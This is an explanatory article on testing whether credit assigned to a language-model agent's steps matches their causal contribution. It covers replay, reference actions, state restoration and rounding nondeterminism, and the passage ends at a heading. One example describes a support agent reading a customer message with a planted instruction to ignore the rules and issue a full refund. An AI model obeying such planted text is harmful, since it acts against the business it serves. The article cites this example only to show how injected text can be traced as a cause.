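# Testing whether the credit given to an agent's steps matches what those steps caused

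## What step credit is and what it would mean for it to be faithful

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision in a sequence contributed to a result that arrives only at the end. Marvin Minsky posed it in 1961 as the question of how to divide credit for a complex strategy's success among the many decisions behind it, a line quoted in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026). The problem arises again with language-model agents, in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, reading the replies and deciding what to do next.

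A step is one decision by the agent, usually a message or a tool call, together with the environment's reply. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A language model samples its actions from a probability distribution, so two attempts from the same starting point can go differently. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and in most agent tasks the only reward comes at the end, when the tests pass or fail. Credit is the number a method assigns to a step as its share in the outcome.

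A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), hardly tries to divide the reward at all. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives the score

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where R is the attempt's own reward. Every action in the attempt inherits that one number, which, as Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out, leaves pivotal actions looking the same as redundant ones. If four attempts in ten succeed, each step of a successful attempt gets about +1.22 and each step of a failed one about −0.82, whatever the step was.

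This is a problem for agents because their trajectories are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey preprint by Chenchen Zhang (2026), cites a setup on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If a bad tool call at turn 3 makes such an attempt fail, the dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty.

Uniform credit can still work over enough attempts, because a useless step turns up in both successes and failures, and the pushes toward and away from it cancel. But this can take a great many attempts when one number has to serve a hundred decisions. Finer credit has a different weakness. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AdaStep* that the return following a step also depends on later actions, the environment's transitions and the length of the trajectory, so a step can look good because of what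 came after it.

### Where step credit comes from

Return decomposition splits the final reward of a trajectory into parts assigned to its steps. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *RUDDER*, where a network learns to predict the final return from the sequence of states and actions, and each step's credit is the change in that prediction. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the idea to the reasoning traces of language models.

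A process reward model is trained to score intermediate steps. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some of these models estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate the probability that the partial solution will eventually reach the right answer.

A model judge is a language model prompted to read a trajectory and score its steps. Chenchen Zhang describes two training systems that use such scores. In TARL, a judge rates the turns of a tool-using agent. In CAPO, the language model criticises its own reasoning steps and may overrate them.

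Implicit credit comes from the probabilities a model assigns to the actions taken, often after it is given the outcome. Tan and colleagues put the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measure the probability the model then assigns to each past action. Actions that fit the success well gain credit, and actions that fit it badly lose some.

### A locked room

We can compare all this with a known answer in a small task. An agent must fetch a record from a locked room. In one attempt, it rereads the task (step 1), takes the key (step 2), looks at the key again (step 3), then unlocks the door (step 4) and succeeds. Only the choices at steps 2 and 4 matter. The policy chooses correctly with probability 0.5 at step 2 and 0.8 at step 4, and it cannot undo a wrong choice at either step. The chance of success at the start is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A judge has read the trajectory and divided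 one unit of credit among the four steps.

| Step | Action | Correct? | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Change | Judge's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rereads the task | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Takes the key | Yes | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Looks at the key again | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Unlocks the door | Yes | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 0.2 |

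The judge gives half of its credit to steps 1 and 3, which changed nothing, and its highest score to the second look at the key. Whether this makes it a bad judge depends on which of at least four things its scores were supposed to measure.

### Correctness, prediction, contribution, usefulness

A step is correct if it is right when judged by itself, such as a valid inference, a well-formed call, or a sensible action given what the agent knew. All four steps in the locked room are correct, so a perfect correctness checker would give them the same score. A checker can often judge mathematics line by line, but Chenchen Zhang observes that this is rarely possible in agent tasks because, for example, the quality of a search query depends on what the search returns.

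A prediction of success, called a value in reinforcement learning, is the chance that the agent will finish the task from its current state. If credit is this prediction, step 3 gets 0.8, the same as taking the key in step 2, because its score includes everything step 2 achieved. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a search over partial solutions, a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 can therefore rank above one that raises it by 0.20, because the first step started from a more promising position.

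Training a process reward model to predict success also gives different results from training it to judge correctness. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained one model on some 860,000 solutions whose steps they had labelled by letting a model complete each one eight times and checking the answers, which in effect labels steps by predicted success. They trained a second on the same solutions, with a language model labelling the steps for correctness. On ProcessBench, a benchmark that requires finding the first wrong step, the first model reached an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions) of 40.1 and the second 46.5. A third, trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples, reached 56.5. The order reversed when the task was to pick the best of eight answers, with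 scores of 65.9, 65.3 and 64.9 respectively. Those gaps are small, and a plain majority vote (66.2) beat all three, so the reversal deserves less weight than the ProcessBench gap, which is harder to dismiss. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain that gap by noting that a model can reach a right answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a right one.

A step's contribution is how much the chance of success changes when a stated alternative replaces the step and the agent continues from there. The "change" column compares each step with what the policy would have done on average in its place, giving contributions of 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.2. A step is idle if replacing or removing it does not change the chance of success, and pivotal if replay measures a non-zero contribution. Li and colleagues require that an action get zero credit if it did not cause the outcome and some credit if it did, and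 that among actions compared with the same baseline, those with larger effects get more.

Li and colleagues add a case in which the reward is misleading. One opening move takes the agent to a branch where a coin flip decides the reward, whatever the agent's last action is. When the flip gives a reward, it comes directly after an action that had no influence on it. Of the methods they compared, only their own and the standard advantage (the value of the action minus the average value at that point) gave that action zero credit.

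A correct step that contributes nothing is easy to find. Setlur and colleagues give the example of a solver that begins by restating the question. The restatement is accurate and relevant, but a capable solver succeeds just as often without it. A score that predicts success will still be high at that step, because the solver was already likely to succeed.

Conversely, a wrong step can be pivotal because it helps. Suppose a coding agent asks for a file that does not exist. The error message lists the contents of the folder, and the agent spots the file that holds the bug and drops its plan to edit something else. Replacing the mistaken call with a valid but uninformative one would lower the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues make the general point for mathematical reasoning, where a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the answer. A wrong step can also be pivotal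 by ruining the attempt, as leaving the key behind would in the locked room.

Of the four, usefulness for training is the most loosely connected to the others. It is easy to confuse with contribution because better training is the usual reason for wanting step credit. Setlur and colleagues show that if a method perfectly computes each step's progress under the agent's own policy and adds it to the outcome reward, the average policy-gradient update is the same as with the outcome reward alone. Accurate credit could still reduce noise when there are few samples. They instead measured progress under a different solver, which improved sample efficiency five- to sixfold and accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards. Credit measured this way need not match what the steps contributed for the agent being trained.

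Unfaithful credit can also be harmless to training. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, a single-author preprint that has since been revised, Haiyue Zhang (2026) recalls a standard result that adding to a step's credit any amount that depends only on the history before it can change how the steps rank without changing the expected update. For example, adding 0.5 to the credit for whatever the agent does at the third turn in the locked room gives the idle look at the key the highest credit, but the average direction of learning stays the same. A training gain is therefore weak evidence that the credit was faithful.

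### What faithful credit would have to match

Credit is faithful when it agrees with measured contribution, and a claim of faithfulness must specify whether the agreement is in order, sign or size. In the locked-room example, the judge correctly ranks step 2 above step 4, but it gives the most credit to step 3, which contributed nothing. Its credit is also wrong in size. It assigns the four steps 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, while their measured contributions, scaled to add up to one, are 0, 0.67, 0 and 0.33.

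The other methods would disagree on this task even with exact probabilities. Return decomposition would do well. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best possible redistribution gives each step the difference between successive values. Here, the key gets 0.4 and the door gets 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 is what the agent could expect before it did anything. A predictive process reward model would return 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0.

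Implicit credit is a less obvious case. By Bayes' rule, dividing the probability of each action given success by its probability before the outcome is known gives the chance of success after the step divided by the chance before it. The four ratios here are 1, 2, 1 and 1.25, so both idle steps correctly get the neutral value of 1. But the prior probability of an action is awkward to compute for free text, so Tan and colleagues substitute the average hindsight probability over the trajectory. If the policy always rereads the task and always looks at the key twice, all four actions have probability 1 given success. Every ratio is then 1, and the key gets the same credit as the rereading. Real probabilities will be messier than in this toy example, but it shows how one practical shortcut can break the link between credit and contribution even when the underlying principle is sound.

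A step's contribution also differs from a judge's opinion of it. *My FAULT* (2026) proposes a training method for agents and tests where the method places blame by comparing it with an independent model judge. In each of 300 failed trajectories, the judge marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would most likely have rescued the attempt. The step the method penalised most was the judge's step in 82 of them, and the method ranked the judge's step well above chance (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.494, against 0.266 for random ranking). Although a decisive error is defined causally, the judge picked it by reading a transcript, so the figures show agreement between two scorers, either of which could be crediting or blaming idle steps.

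### The order of work in a test

Measuring a step's contribution requires executed replay, which means restoring the state before the step, taking an action there, and actually running the agent and the environment to the end. Haiyue Zhang does this in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) re-runs agents from a changed step to trace their failures.

The tester first chooses a reference action, or a distribution of actions, to compare with the actual step. For step 3 of the locked room, the reference action might be reading the sign on the wall. This choice has to come before any measurement because, as Chenchen Zhang stresses, a different reference action, or a different policy for the rest of the run, defines a different quantity. The tester then returns the run to its state before step 3, with the key in the agent's hand and the door still locked.

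Each continuation then runs the agent from the restored state to the end of the task. Some continuations start with the actual step and others with the reference action. The actual step needs to be re-run because the recorded success was only one sample, and the policy fails one time in five from that point. If both sets of runs succeed about 80% of the time, step 3 appears to make no difference to whether the agent succeeds.

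The tester does the same for the other steps, then scores the judge's credit against the measured contributions in whichever respect the claim of faithfulness specified. Finally, the tester runs the whole procedure on tasks whose pivotal steps the designer fixed in advance. If the replay finds a large effect for the second look at the key, there is a fault in its restoring, sampling or choice of reference. A high agreement score with some judge would have hidden that fault.

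## Choosing what a step is compared with

A step's contribution is the difference between two chances of success: the agent's chance when it continues from the recorded action, and its chance when it continues from whatever the tester puts in that action's place. The choice of replacement can make the most important step in a trajectory rank second or appear to have no effect.

Chenchen Zhang writes the contribution as

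Δ_u(q_u; ρ) = E[ R(τ^(u←a)) − R(τ^(u←a′)) | z_u⁻ matched, a′ ~ q_u, ρ ].

- u is the unit under test. Here it is a step, but it could also be a token or a message between agents.
- a is the action the agent took at u, and a′ is the reference action.
- q_u is the distribution from which the tester draws a′. It may put all its weight on one action.
- z_u⁻ is the state just before u, including everything that affects what follows. "Matched" means that both branches start from it.
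- τ^(u←a) is the trajectory that results from taking a at u and letting the agent continue, and τ^(u←a′) is the same with the reference action.
- R is the reward at the end.
- ρ is everything else about the run: the policy that continues, how many steps it gets, the checker that scores the result, and the treatment of randomness.
- E is the average over the draws of a′ and over chance in the continuations.

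If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, Δ is the difference between two probabilities of success. Δ depends on q_u and ρ, so two testers who choose these differently can get different values of Δ without either having made a mistake.

### Two references, two orders

In the locked room, the contributions of 0.4 for the key and 0.2 for the door came from comparing each action with an action newly sampled from the policy. The tester could instead force the wrong action at each step, which makes success impossible, or force the right action, which the agent took anyway.

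| Step | Against a fresh draw | Against the wrong action | Against the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, takes the key | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| 4, unlocks the door | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |

The key step contributes more than the door step when each is compared with a fresh draw from the policy, but less when each is compared with the wrong action. The ranking changes because a fresh draw often repeats the action the agent took, which leaves no difference to measure. With two options, if the policy picks the right one with probability p, the contribution against a fresh draw is (1 − p) times the contribution against the wrong action, so it shrinks as the agent picks the right action more reliably. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the key and 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 for the door.

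The judge in the earlier example gave the key a credit of 0.3 and the door 0.2. That order is correct under only one of the two references, so readers can't interpret the result of testing that judge unless they know which reference action the test used.

There is good reason to prefer the fresh draw when the credit will be used for training. *DeltaTrace* (2026) explains that the expected difference in return between an action and a reference drawn from the same policy equals the action's advantage, which policy-gradient training needs. A method meant to estimate the advantage should therefore be tested against that reference.

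But *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author draft, points out that if the policy always chooses the same action at some step, redrawing the action never changes it, and the measured effect is exactly zero however much depends on the step. For example, an agent that always unlocks a door would get no credit for unlocking it. Mahale proposes reporting how often the redraw produced a different action. If it never did, the test can't show whether the step mattered.

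### What the tester can change

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Jaineet Shah defines five operations on a recorded run: redrawing an action, forcing a specific action, replacing a tool's reply, editing the history and swapping the model. Two other common interventions are substituting a known good action (a special case of forcing) and deleting the step.

| Intervention | Question it answers |
|---|---|
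| Redraw the action from the same policy | Was this action better or worse than what the agent usually does here? |
| Force a chosen action | How would this particular alternative have done? |
| Substitute a known good action | Could one correction here have rescued the run? |
| Change the tool's reply | How much did the outcome depend on this information? |
| Edit the history | Did something the agent had already read drive its decision? |
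| Swap the model from here on | Could a different agent have done better from this point? |
| Delete the step | Did the run need anything here at all? |

Shah calls the redraw the null intervention because the policy, history and tools stay the same. The redraw requires no judgement about what the agent should have done.

Forcing an action gives the tester more opportunity to bias the result. The second look at the key contributes nothing compared with anything the agent would plausibly do instead, but it contributes 0.8 compared with dropping the key down a drain. Almost any step makes a large difference if the alternative is bad enough, so it also matters whether the alternative is realistic.

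*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses forcing to grade diagnoses of failed runs in a simulated back office. A model reads the run, names a step and proposes one replacement action, and the original agent then continues five times from there. One 44-step run failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the thirteen models rewrote the email at step 43. All five continuations succeeded with seven of these rewrites, and four in five succeeded with the other two, compared with one in five with the original email. Another two models made the agent look up a particular order at step 34, after which three in five continuations succeeded, compared with none after the original action. The run therefore had at least two places where one change would help. Canale and Soulis warn against assuming that a step is the root cause because changing it repairs the run. For example,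 if an agent skips the policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, changing either step can rescue the run.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for a good action. An analyser model receives a failed trajectory, the error messages and the true solution. Starting from the first step, it proposes a minimal correction to each action, and the system runs on from there. The earliest step whose correction turns failure into success counts as the decisive error. *AgenTracer* therefore identifies the error by replay, whereas the judge in *My FAULT* identified it by reading. *AgenTracer* also corrupts randomly chosen actions in successful runs, and labels the corrupted step as decisive if the run then fails. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled trajectories.

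Substituting good actions can reveal faults but not merit. Every action in the successful locked-room attempt is already right, so substitution gives none of them credit. The method can also find the wrong fault when outcomes depend partly on chance, because the published algorithm runs each correction once and stops at the first success. Suppose the agent takes the key and then makes a mistake at the door. Step 1 needs no correction, but re-running from it succeeds 40% of the time, and the search then attributes the failure to step 1. If that re-run fails, the search moves to step 2, where a re-run succeeds 80% of the time. Over many repetitions, the search would attribute the failure to step 1 in 40% of cases, step 2 in 48%, step 3 in 9.6%, and the door in only 2.4%.

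The problem is severe in this toy case because the agent often recovers on a second try. It would be much smaller for failures that recur on nearly every attempt, which Canale and Soulis selected for. They kept a failed run only if the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and replaying its own action at the first irreversible step led to success at most 20% of the time.

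The analyser in *AgenTracer* sees the actual action before proposing a correction. This is fine for diagnosis but risky for training. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) says that in training, the reference a step is compared with must depend only on the history before that step. Suppose action A leads to success 60% of the time and action B 20%. If an analyser compares A with an alternative that succeeds 80% of the time, and B with one that succeeds 10% of the time, A gets a credit of −0.2 and B gets +0.1. Training on these credits would push the agent towards B, the worse action.

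A step includes the environment's reply, so a tester can also keep the action and change only the reply. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of the ten documents returned by a search and replays the agent from that point, repeating this for every document and every search. This measures the effect of having that document available, not the effect of deciding to search. *AgentCheck* (2026) sits between an agent and its tools and injects faults into the replies to test whether the agent copes with them.

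Editing the history can test the effect of something earlier in the run. Shah describes a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. Removing the instruction just before the agent decides would show whether it caused the refund.

Swapping the model is harder to interpret as credit. If a stronger model finishes one branch and the original model finishes the other, the difference reflects both the step and the quality of everything after it, and the formula requires the same ρ in both branches. Using the stronger model in both is valid, but it measures what the step contributes when the stronger model finishes the task. If that model never fails at the door, taking the key contributes 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 compared with a fresh draw from the original policy, up from 0.4 when the original model finishes.

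Deleting a step is an ambiguous test, though it looks like the most natural one. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) defines an event's effect as the utility of the full trajectory minus its utility with the event replaced by nothing. In the locked room, replacing the step of taking the key with nothing could mean that the agent never took the key, or that it holds the key with no record of picking it up. Mahale rejects removal altogether because it puts the system in situations it would not normally meet.

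In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that in a team of agents that read each other's messages, deleting a message measures the effect of the agent's presence. Credit for a message should instead compare it with other messages the agent might have sent. Suppose the team succeeds 50% of the time on average across the messages the agent might send, 30% with a blank message, and 40% with the actual one. The actual message contributes −0.1 compared with the agent's average, but deletion gives it +0.1. The 0.2 gap between the two scores is the same for every message at that point, so deletion still ranks alternative messages there correctly. But the gap varies between points, so deletion can misrank the steps of a trajectory.

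### Re-running the actual action

Redrawing a step and comparing the result with the recorded outcome, without re-running the actual action, is a shortcut that can overstate the step's effect. In the locked room the recorded outcome is a success, so the effects would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for steps 1 and 2, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for steps 3 and 4. Rereading the task looks as important as taking the key, because redrawing step 1 also makes the agent choose again at steps 2 and 4, and anything that goes wrong there is counted as an effect of step 1.

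Shah notices this problem and handles it by picking the latest step with a detectable effect. Mahale proves that the problem can be as bad as the toy example suggests. On a synthetic four-step chain, a step with no path to the outcome has exactly the same effect as the decisive retrieval on every possible run, so no threshold on the size of the effect can separate them.

Zhang's formula avoids this problem by running both branches, which gives step 1 a credit of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Canale and Soulis call the re-run of the original action a paired placebo. When they replayed the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps of their 62 failed runs, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, scoring repairs against the recorded failure would have credited those recoveries to the diagnosis.

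Choosing a comparison also means choosing how to treat randomness. Mahale's alternative redraws the step but gives every later step the same luck it had in the recorded run. In the locked room, the agent will then certainly succeed at the door if it has the key, so the key contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in this run. In another run, where the agent takes the key but fails at the door, the key contributes 0, since the run fails with or without it. Eight runs in ten are successful, so the average contribution is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, the same as with fresh luck. This agrees with Zhang's remark that sharing randomness between branches does not change the average effect, as long as each branch still follows the declared protocol. For a single run, the two treatments measure different things. Idle steps always get exactly zero under Mahale's version, but a zero does not prove that a step is idle.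 On about one run in ten in the synthetic chain, the decisive retrieval also gets zero because its two routes to the outcome cancel.

### When the comparison identifies the effect

Data identify an effect if enough of them would settle its value. Zhang shows that restored-state comparison does this for Δ under four conditions:

- The tester samples the steps under test from the population that the claim is about.
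- Both branches start from the same effective state, including anything outside the transcript that bears on the result.
- Both actions are possible in that state and mean the same thing whenever the agent takes them.
- Both branches use the same ρ.

The average difference between the paired branches is then an unbiased estimate of Δ. In the locked-room example, the second condition fails if the tester restores the conversation but does not put the key back on the table.

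According to Chen and colleagues, a written record is enough to restore an earlier state if it contains everything that affects what follows, except random components that the tester can redraw from the correct distribution. They offer no guarantee if anything else is missing, such as the state of an outside website.

Many credit methods work from logs without restoring any state. A tester can also identify a causal effect from logs, but only under stronger assumptions. After the tester matches steps by state, there must be no unrecorded factor that influences both the choice of action and the outcome, and both actions must have some chance of being chosen.

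Zhang proves with a constructed example how badly this can fail. A hidden variable, which we can picture as a lamp, is equally likely to be 0 (off) or 1 (on). The agent presses button 1 when the lamp is on and button 0 when it is off. The log omits the lamp, the text before the decision is always the same, and every run succeeds. Here are two worlds that would produce that log.

| Lamp | Button | Appears in the log? | World A | World B |
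|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | Yes | Success | Success |
| Off | 0 | Yes | Success | Success |
| On | 0 | Never | Failure | Success |
| Off | 1 | Never | Success | Failure |

In world A, button 1 always works and button 0 works half the time, so pressing 1 rather than 0 has an average effect of 1 − ½ = +½. In world B, button 0 always works and button 1 works half the time, so the effect is ½ − 1 = −½. Both worlds produce the same logs because they differ only in combinations that never occur. A method that uses only text, action and outcome must give the same answer in both, so it gets the sign wrong in at least one, however many logs of this kind it uses.

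The proof depends on the agent receiving input that the log omits. If the log held the agent's entire input, choices would vary between runs with identical histories only because of sampling, which is unrelated to the lamp, so comparing many such runs would work. Such runs are scarce for long tasks, though, and a log could also omit images, memory contents or system prompts. A model judge may still do well on an incomplete log by using knowledge of how lamps and buttons usually work, but its answer then depends on that knowledge and needs checking against replay.

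### What a claim must declare

Zhang sorts claims about credit into four tiers of evidence: interventions from a restored state, causal inference from logs with stated assumptions, counterfactuals computed inside a model, and predictions or other proxies. Any of the four may be useful for training. Zhang proposes a six-entry form, the CA-ID Card (short for credit assignment and identification), to keep claims from exceeding their evidence. The right-hand column shows the form filled in for a replay test of the locked-room judge.

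| Entry | What the claim must declare | Locked-room test |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and target | The unit, the reference distribution and the contrast | One step; a fresh draw from the policy; difference in chance of success |
| Effective state | What the state contains, and whether the tester observed, matched or restored it | Transcript, position of the key and state of the door, all restored |
| Source of the intervention | A real re-run, a match in the logs or a model's estimate | A real re-run of agent and room |
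| Downstream protocol | The continuing policy, time limit, checker and treatment of randomness | Same policy, run to the end, record fetched or not, fresh luck in both branches |
| Support and uncertainty | Whether both actions can occur, the number of repetitions, and an interval or target for precision | 200 continuations per branch, with a 95% interval |
| Use in training | How the credit enters the update | None; the contributions only grade the judge |

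The Card also calls for evidence that could show the claim is wrong. For instance, a claim based on a weaker form of replay needs a comparison with exact replay on some of the same cases. Zhang acknowledges that no independent group has yet tested whether filling in the Card improves claims. However, in Zhang's audit of 42 papers on credit methods, 21 reported no measure of uncertainty, which is one of the gaps the Card targets.

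Under the first entry, anyone making a claim must show that it holds for other plausible choices of unit and reference. "The key mattered more than the door" fails that check, but "the second look at the key did not deserve the highest credit" holds whether the reference is the fresh draw or a wrong action the agent might actually take.

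## Restoring the state before a step

There is little to restore in the locked room, but a real agent may have edited forty files, logged into a web service and left a server running. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) separates the state of the environment, the state of the running processes (including random streams) and the history that the agent sees. The model's internal state also matters.

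| What to restore | Examples | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Files, database rows, web pages, the clock | The second branch finds a file that the first one created |
| Running processes | Logged-in sessions, open connections, data in memory | The files go back, but a server keeps using its old copy |
| Message history | Instructions, past actions, tool replies | The system prompt is missing |
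| Model's decoding state | Stored results for text already processed | The next token's probabilities shift slightly |
| Random streams | Seeds, and how many numbers the run has already used | A tool fails in the original run and works in the replay |

If both branches start from the same restored copy, the difference between them is a real effect of the step, but it may be the effect in a situation the agent was never in. To rule that out, the tester also needs to continue the restored copy with nothing changed and compare the result with the original run.

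### Three ways back

A checkpoint saves the environment's state at a given step so that it can be reloaded later. Reloading is quick even for late steps, but it restores only what the checkpoint's designer thought to save. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had this problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They copied the saved database files back, but the program kept using the databases already in memory and raised no error. They noticed only because they compared the contents after restoring. After they cleared the memory, all 25 restored copies, from five tasks, behaved identically.

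Re-execution starts a fresh environment and repeats the recorded actions, with no model choosing them. It rebuilds sessions and processes as well as files. It is slow when the step is late in the run, it repeats every side effect, and it goes wrong if a website has changed since the original run. Guanghui Min and colleagues used it at 590 points in AppWorld runs because the environment's own save function did not preserve its servers' state. They checked each rebuild with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that this hash covered the list of actions and not the resulting state, which can differ even when the actions are the same.

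Re-execution is different from having the model write the early steps again, because the model may write different ones. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the benchmark *Who&When Pro* criticizes *AgenTracer* for this, but does not measure how far *AgenTracer*'s trajectories drift.

The third way is to feed the text from before the step back to the model. This restores the model's context but not the environment, so an agent test has to combine it with one of the other two ways. For a mathematics problem with no tools, the text seems to be the entire state, and credit methods such as VinePPO assume that feeding it back is enough.

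### A snapshot can match and still be wrong

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested checkpoints in AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark whose tools can fail at random. A fixed script, rather than a language model, chose the actions, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. They restored 24 states and counted how many continued differently from the original run.

| Comparison | States that diverged, 5% tool failures | States that diverged, 20% tool failures |
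|---|---|---|
| Second full run with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Recorded actions re-executed with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored, same seed set again | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored snapshots compared with each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored with its place in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots were byte-identical, so comparing hashes could not reveal the problem. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the original run might have used the first seven by the time of the snapshot. A restored process with the same seed starts again from the first. All five restored copies did this, so they matched each other perfectly but differed from the original about as often as unrelated random sequences would (an expected 45% and 84% of states).

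The final result never changed in this experiment, because the script retried a tool when it failed. A language model might give up or change its plan instead, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test.

How much the exact position in the random stream matters depends on which contribution the tester wants to measure. If the contribution is averaged over new random draws, the replay only has to produce tool failures at the right rate, not repeat the original ones. Mahale's version gives later steps the same draws they had in the recorded run, so the replay must resume from the exact position in the stream. When averaging over new draws, each continuation needs its own recorded seed. If sixteen continuations all restart from the same seed, they meet the same sequence of tool failures, so in effect they sample the environment's randomness only once.

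### Why feeding the text back is not exact

As a language model generates text, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache. Feeding the text back makes the model recompute them. With exact arithmetic the results would be the same, but computers round, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. Keeping running totals at higher precision reduces these differences but does not eliminate them.

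The order of addition changes because servers process many requests together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor, called kernels, can split up a sum differently depending on what else is in the batch. They can also split it differently when the model reads a long prompt all at once than when it generates one token at a time. The resulting differences in probability are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and everything after that token may then differ.

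In a single-author preprint, *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how much this affects credit. The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Matteson assigned credit to single tokens, not agent steps. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and Matteson picked tokens where the model's first choice was less than about 2.7 times as likely as its second. A token's credit was the share of continuations that reached the right answer after the actual token, minus the share after the best alternative.

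Matteson estimated each credit three times, using the same random seeds:

1. The first pass resumed from the stored cache, which held the state the model had been in when it wrote the solution.
2. The second pass repeated the same requests, to show how much the estimates change when the method stays the same.
3. The third pass cleared the cache and fed the text back.

The table shows how often a token's credit had a different sign (positive, zero or negative) in the second and third passes than in the first. It includes only tokens that had non-zero credit in at least one pass. Matteson computed the gaps before rounding.

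| Model and setting | Text fed back | Exact repeat | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 continuations per branch | 33.8% | 15.1% | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 continuations | 35.7% | 10.4% | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 continuations | 36.8% | 23.0% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 continuation, always the likeliest token | 40.2% | 13.8% | 26.5 |
| A Qwen2.5-7B model trained with GRPO, 4 continuations | 35.4% | 9.1% | 26.3 |
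| Phi-4-mini, 4 continuations | 48.6% | 20.8% | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 continuations, batch-invariant kernels | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Across the six ordinary configurations and three models, feeding the text back changed the estimate 14 to 28 percentage points more often than exact repetition did. The gap falls to between 7 and 21 points if we count only tokens that had non-zero credit in the first pass. This measure is arguably fairer, because under the main one the third pass can add tokens to the count by giving them credit.

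Most changes were between zero and a non-zero value. Feeding the text back flipped the sign of the credit for only 0.5 to 6.2% of tokens, compared with 0 to 5.9% for exact repetition. In the main configuration, the average shift was −0.011 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.006), so there was no clear bias and averages over many tokens should be largely unaffected.

Choosing individual tokens is less safe. Matteson selected the tokens whose credit had an absolute value of at least 0.5, as methods that look for critical tokens do. The overlap between the sets chosen in the first and third passes (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either) ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. With exact repetition, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.96. A test of step credit could have the same problem, because the line between idle and pivotal steps is also at zero.

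Exact repeats, with the same requests, seeds and method, still changed 9 to 23% of estimates, which matters at least as much as the gap. One estimate from a few continuations is therefore poor evidence that a particular token, or probably a particular step, had no effect. When testers draw fresh seeds, as most do, the rounding noise probably adds little to the sampling noise, which they can reduce with more continuations.

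Batch-invariant kernels remove the rounding problem by adding numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch and whether the model is processing existing text or generating new text. They run somewhat slower. Matteson credits the fix to Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab. With these kernels, all three passes gave identical estimates for 395 tokens, 106 of which had non-zero credit. This is good evidence that rounding caused the disagreements, since a bug in the test code would probably still have caused them after the change of kernels.

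The experiments used one set of problems, one inference engine and one type of processor, and covered only close decisions. Matteson never repeated the third pass, so we don't know how much its results vary. Matteson discloses developing a tool for saving a model's decoding state, but recommends batch-invariant kernels ahead of that approach.

Testers who use a model through a provider usually can't choose its kernels. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs is a very small sample, but testers can't assume that a seed makes a hosted model's replies repeatable.

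### What studies report, and a proposed standard

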